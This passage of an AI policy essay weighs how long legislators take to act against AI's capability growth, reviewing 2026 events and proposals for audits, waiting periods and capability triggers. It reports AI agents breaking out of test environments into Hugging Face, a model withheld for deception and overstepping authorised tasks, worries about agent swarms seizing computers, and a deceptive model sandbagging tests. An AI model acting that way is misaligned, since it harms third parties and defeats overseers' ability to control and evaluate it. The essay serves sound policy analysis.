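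The sixth step is whether the rule reduces the danger. Most American rules so far could pass the first five steps without reducing it. For example, a company can publish a weak safety plan, follow it and report its accidents on time. A federal disclosure law would be worth having because inspectors and voters need the information. But Soroka and Wlezien's findings suggest it would also satisfy some of the public demand that produced it, which might make it harder for Congress to pass a second law limiting what companies can build.

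## Whether there is enough time between warning and harm

Congress may pass a disclosure law in 2027 and a stronger law a few years later. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how dangerous AI becomes in the meantime. Institutions succeed only if they have a working rule in place before irreversible harm occurs. For earlier technologies, the time from warning to working rule ranged from about two years for thalidomide to half a century for leaded petrol. AI systems also become more capable while legislators debate them, whereas a litre of leaded petrol stayed equally poisonous throughout.

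### How far AI moves during a delay

If a capability doubles every d months, then during a lag of L months it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/d)

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a figure that can serve as d. It tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by how long they take a person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months. The table uses both figures.

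| Response lag | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | About 3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | About 35 times |
| 10 years | About 1 billion times | About 145,000 times |

Suppose a legislature starts work on a rule when AI can do a task that takes a person one working day. At the faster rate, AI can do eight-day tasks a year later, and after three years it can do tasks that would take a person about two years. Extending the trend to ten years gives an absurd result, a single task that would take a person four million years. Nobody should extend it that far, but it suggests that legislators can't know what a rule with a ten-year lag will regulate.

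The length of the tasks a model can complete is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as likely to help a terrorist. Some harms also require laboratories, money or other people's trust, and access to these isn't doubling every four months, as task length is. The trend could slow if companies run short of chips or electricity.

The same formula gives the length of the warning window. If harm becomes irreversible once AI is k times as capable as it was at the first clear warning, the window is:

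warning window = d × log₂(k)

If k is 10, the window is about 13 months when capability doubles every four months and about 23 months when it doubles every seven. If the doubling time d were twice as long, the window would be too, so slowing AI down can do as much good as speeding legislators up. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, made this argument to AP in December, saying a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws.

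### Time for a second attempt

At 80 per cent a step, a society completes the six steps from danger to safety only about 26 per cent of the time, but it can often try again. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.8⁶)⁵ ≈ 0.78

So an institution that usually fails can still be fairly reliable in the long run, if people survive the failures and have time to try again. If each attempt takes two years, five attempts take ten years. Four years allows only two attempts, which lowers the chance of success to about 46 per cent.

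Irreversible failures have a similar effect. Suppose each failed attempt has a one in five chance of causing irreversible harm before the next can begin. The chance that one of the five attempts succeeds in time then falls from 78 per cent to about 59 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a superintelligence that could kill everyone, there would be no second attempt.

These numbers are illustrative, and assuming that the attempts are independent is too optimistic. An AI bill that fails in the Senate in 2027 will probably face most of the same senators, lobbyists and objections in 2028. If nothing changed between attempts, the fifth would fail for the same reason as the first, and the chance would stay at 26 per cent. People do learn from failure, but sometimes they learn to ask for less, as California's legislators did after the governor vetoed their stronger bill.

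### AI that helps to build AI

All these calculations treat d as fixed, but d will shrink if AI speeds up AI research. If capability doubled every two months, it would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this speedup has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

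OpenAI's figures give him some support. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

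Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. It also reports that researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with an AI assistant. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop".

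Using a different measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a measure of how close research is to running itself. If the tasks Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in August that AI made its research significantly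 faster but not yet twice as fast.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to powerful chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would any other submission.

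They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, fixed broken equipment and run hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within the first ten hours, both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, and they left more than half of their budget unused. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of starting again.

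Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, but companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended, rather than improving a score that a computer can check. If most of it is improving such scores, AI could greatly speed up AI development without ever writing a good paper. In November, Kapoor and colleagues described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

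On this evidence, AI is already shortening the time between models, but people still supply most of the judgement. A runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one has not started. If it starts, people inside the companies may be slow to notice. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. Automated monitors check every action, and people review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

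### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 tested the argument that small AI disasters will make people act before a large one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while taking a test of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

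The table gives the main responses in order.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 1 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and temporarily shuts down a service it uses for training |
| 21 July | 2 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 7 August | 19 | OpenAI moves its Astra model to more secure research environments |
| 26 August | 38 | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the incident |
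| 12 September | 55 | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down and promises to let in outside evaluators |
| 16 September | 59 | OpenAI says it will regularly report unauthorised AI behaviour |
| 28 September | 71 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | 72 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 30 November | 134 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |
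| 4 December | 138 | Congress has several bills and drafts, but no consensus on what a law should contain |

OpenAI acted within a day and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The federal government took ten weeks to produce a voluntary agreement. Congress had passed nothing after four and a half months. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have slightly more than doubled in that time.

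In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Counted from the essay's date, that period would end between March and September 2027. Even a law passed early in the new Congress might not be in force by then. Amodei was describing a worry rather than a forecast, and he runs a company with an interest in the rules, but this is one of the few published estimates of the time available that can be compared with a legislature's calendar. The damage would be enormous, though people could recover from most of it.

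### Danger or publicity

A company that fears danger, rather than bad publicity, will act before the story breaks and keep acting after people lose interest. OpenAI's first steps look like a response to danger. It shut down its training service the day before it told the public. No scandal forced the restrictions of 7 August, which followed early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy.

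The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over its own test results before the model had hurt anyone outside the company. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

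However, OpenAI shelved the release ten weeks after a very public embarrassment, when another incident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders could not tell how bad the model was or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, was much better. Shelving a release also does little about what happens inside the company.

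Other evidence suggests that the embarrassment mattered. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. These signs appeared weeks before the breach, when few people outside the company could have known about them. OpenAI's researchers also found other uses for the computing power freed by the August restrictions. In the following week, OpenAI cut Astra's share by a further 59 per cent, but extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. OpenAI disclosed this and said that any discussion of slowing AI should cover what happens to the spare computing power.

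Public attention also seems to have influenced the September calls for a slowdown. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that anxiety grew after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared within days, but it wasn't only a reaction to Coxon, because OpenAI's chief scientist had made a similar appeal over the first weekend of September, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

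Trump's response is harder to explain as a change in his view of the danger. He called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules after Amodei's essay, then signed the accord 17 days after it appeared. In the same month, his administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could be useful in an emergency whatever the president's motives.

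Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company acting without a scandal of its own. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But the delay is short, and smaller-scale research continued.

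A response to publicity can still make people safer, but it leaves out dangers that make no headlines.

Even a famous warning can be misread at first. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI initially saw the July break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better security would make it harder for models to get out, but fixing the misalignment requires models that don't try to. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people.

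### Too early and too late

Legislators who want to act before the next incident face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

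Amodei used this dilemma to explain Anthropic's record in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a detailed law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the effort.

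Anthropic therefore favoured starting with transparency. Companies would publish their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could threaten banks and power grids through hacking, and he expected biological risks to follow.

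His argument works well against long lists of technical requirements, but less well against general duties such as keeping the ability to shut a model down. California's vetoed 2024 bill, about which he says he had mixed feelings, included that duty. People could see why an off switch would be useful without knowing the exact form of the danger. AP reports that some members of Congress were again proposing a "kill switch" requirement in December 2026, so the country may have lost two years in adopting one.

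*We Must Pace the Frontier* also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. It compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, in its view, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is reasonable for technical research, but governments could have used a slowdown in 2023 to train inspectors, develop ways of verifying agreements and talk to China, none of which required better models.

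The speed of AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. According to Amodei, it was too early for strict rules in 2024, and by June 2026 governments were at least a year behind. The period when legislators knew enough and could still act in time was therefore very short, perhaps shorter than one two-year Congress.

### What Amodei now proposes

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators inspect before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against officials using this power to reward friends or punish critics.

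His next proposal went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants AI to develop more slowly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

- Companies must assess the risks before they start training or using a new frontier model internally, as well as before they release it.
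- A government body or approved outsiders must test and audit models, and officials can block a dangerous one from release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators can extend the wait.
- Officials can stop a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

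The largest change since June is the power to regulate training and internal use. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's ideas about what to regulate changed considerably in less than six months, which gives some support to his earlier concern about writing detailed rules too soon.

The waiting period would directly lengthen the doubling time. If each doubling required one new model, 90 days would stretch a four-month doubling time to at most about seven months, roughly what it was before. It would reach seven months only if all progress stopped during the wait, but researchers would keep working with older models, as OpenAI's did in August. Anthropic is trying a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days.

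Critics doubt that the rules would be strong enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but thinks companies could find ways around them. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for the law and another for real use, and that evaluators have had less access than the companies promised in September. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would give people far more time between warning and harm than a 90-day wait, but it would need more political support and, eventually, other countries to take part.

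### Rules that wait for a trigger

Amodei's fifth principle suggests a way to ease Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators can pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if AI reaches a specified level. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a rule more easily, because it will never apply if they are right. In terms of the six steps, most of the persuading, campaigning and voting happens before the warning. The remaining response lag is mainly the time it takes to notice that AI has reached the level and to enforce the rule.

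Companies already make what Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain protections. Karnofsky compares these commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. He thinks research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. OpenAI restricted Astra in August on preliminary evidence, which shows that an if-then rule can work quickly. However, OpenAI had written the rule itself and could have changed it.

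The hardest part is choosing what to measure. Computing power is easy to count, but dangerous models will probably need less of it as methods improve, so a threshold that is sensible today may soon miss them. Anthropic's June proposal would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train a model and also have large AI revenues or research budgets, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic would review the thresholds every year and eventually replace them with measures of what a model can do.

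Capability is more closely tied to the danger but harder to measure. Testers may not discover everything a model can do, and a deceptive model might perform badly on purpose. A company that expects strict rules above a certain score also has a reason not to look hard for abilities that would raise the score. A law could reduce these problems by using several triggers, so that a very large training run, a serious incident or a sharp rise in the share of research done by AI would each be enough to bring the rules into force. Independent evaluators would have to do the measuring.

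Legislators can also back down as the date approaches, as the European Union's did when they postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. This may be less of a problem in the United States. The filibuster and the presidential veto, which make it very hard to pass a strict AI law, would make it just as hard for the industry's allies to repeal one before its triggers were met.
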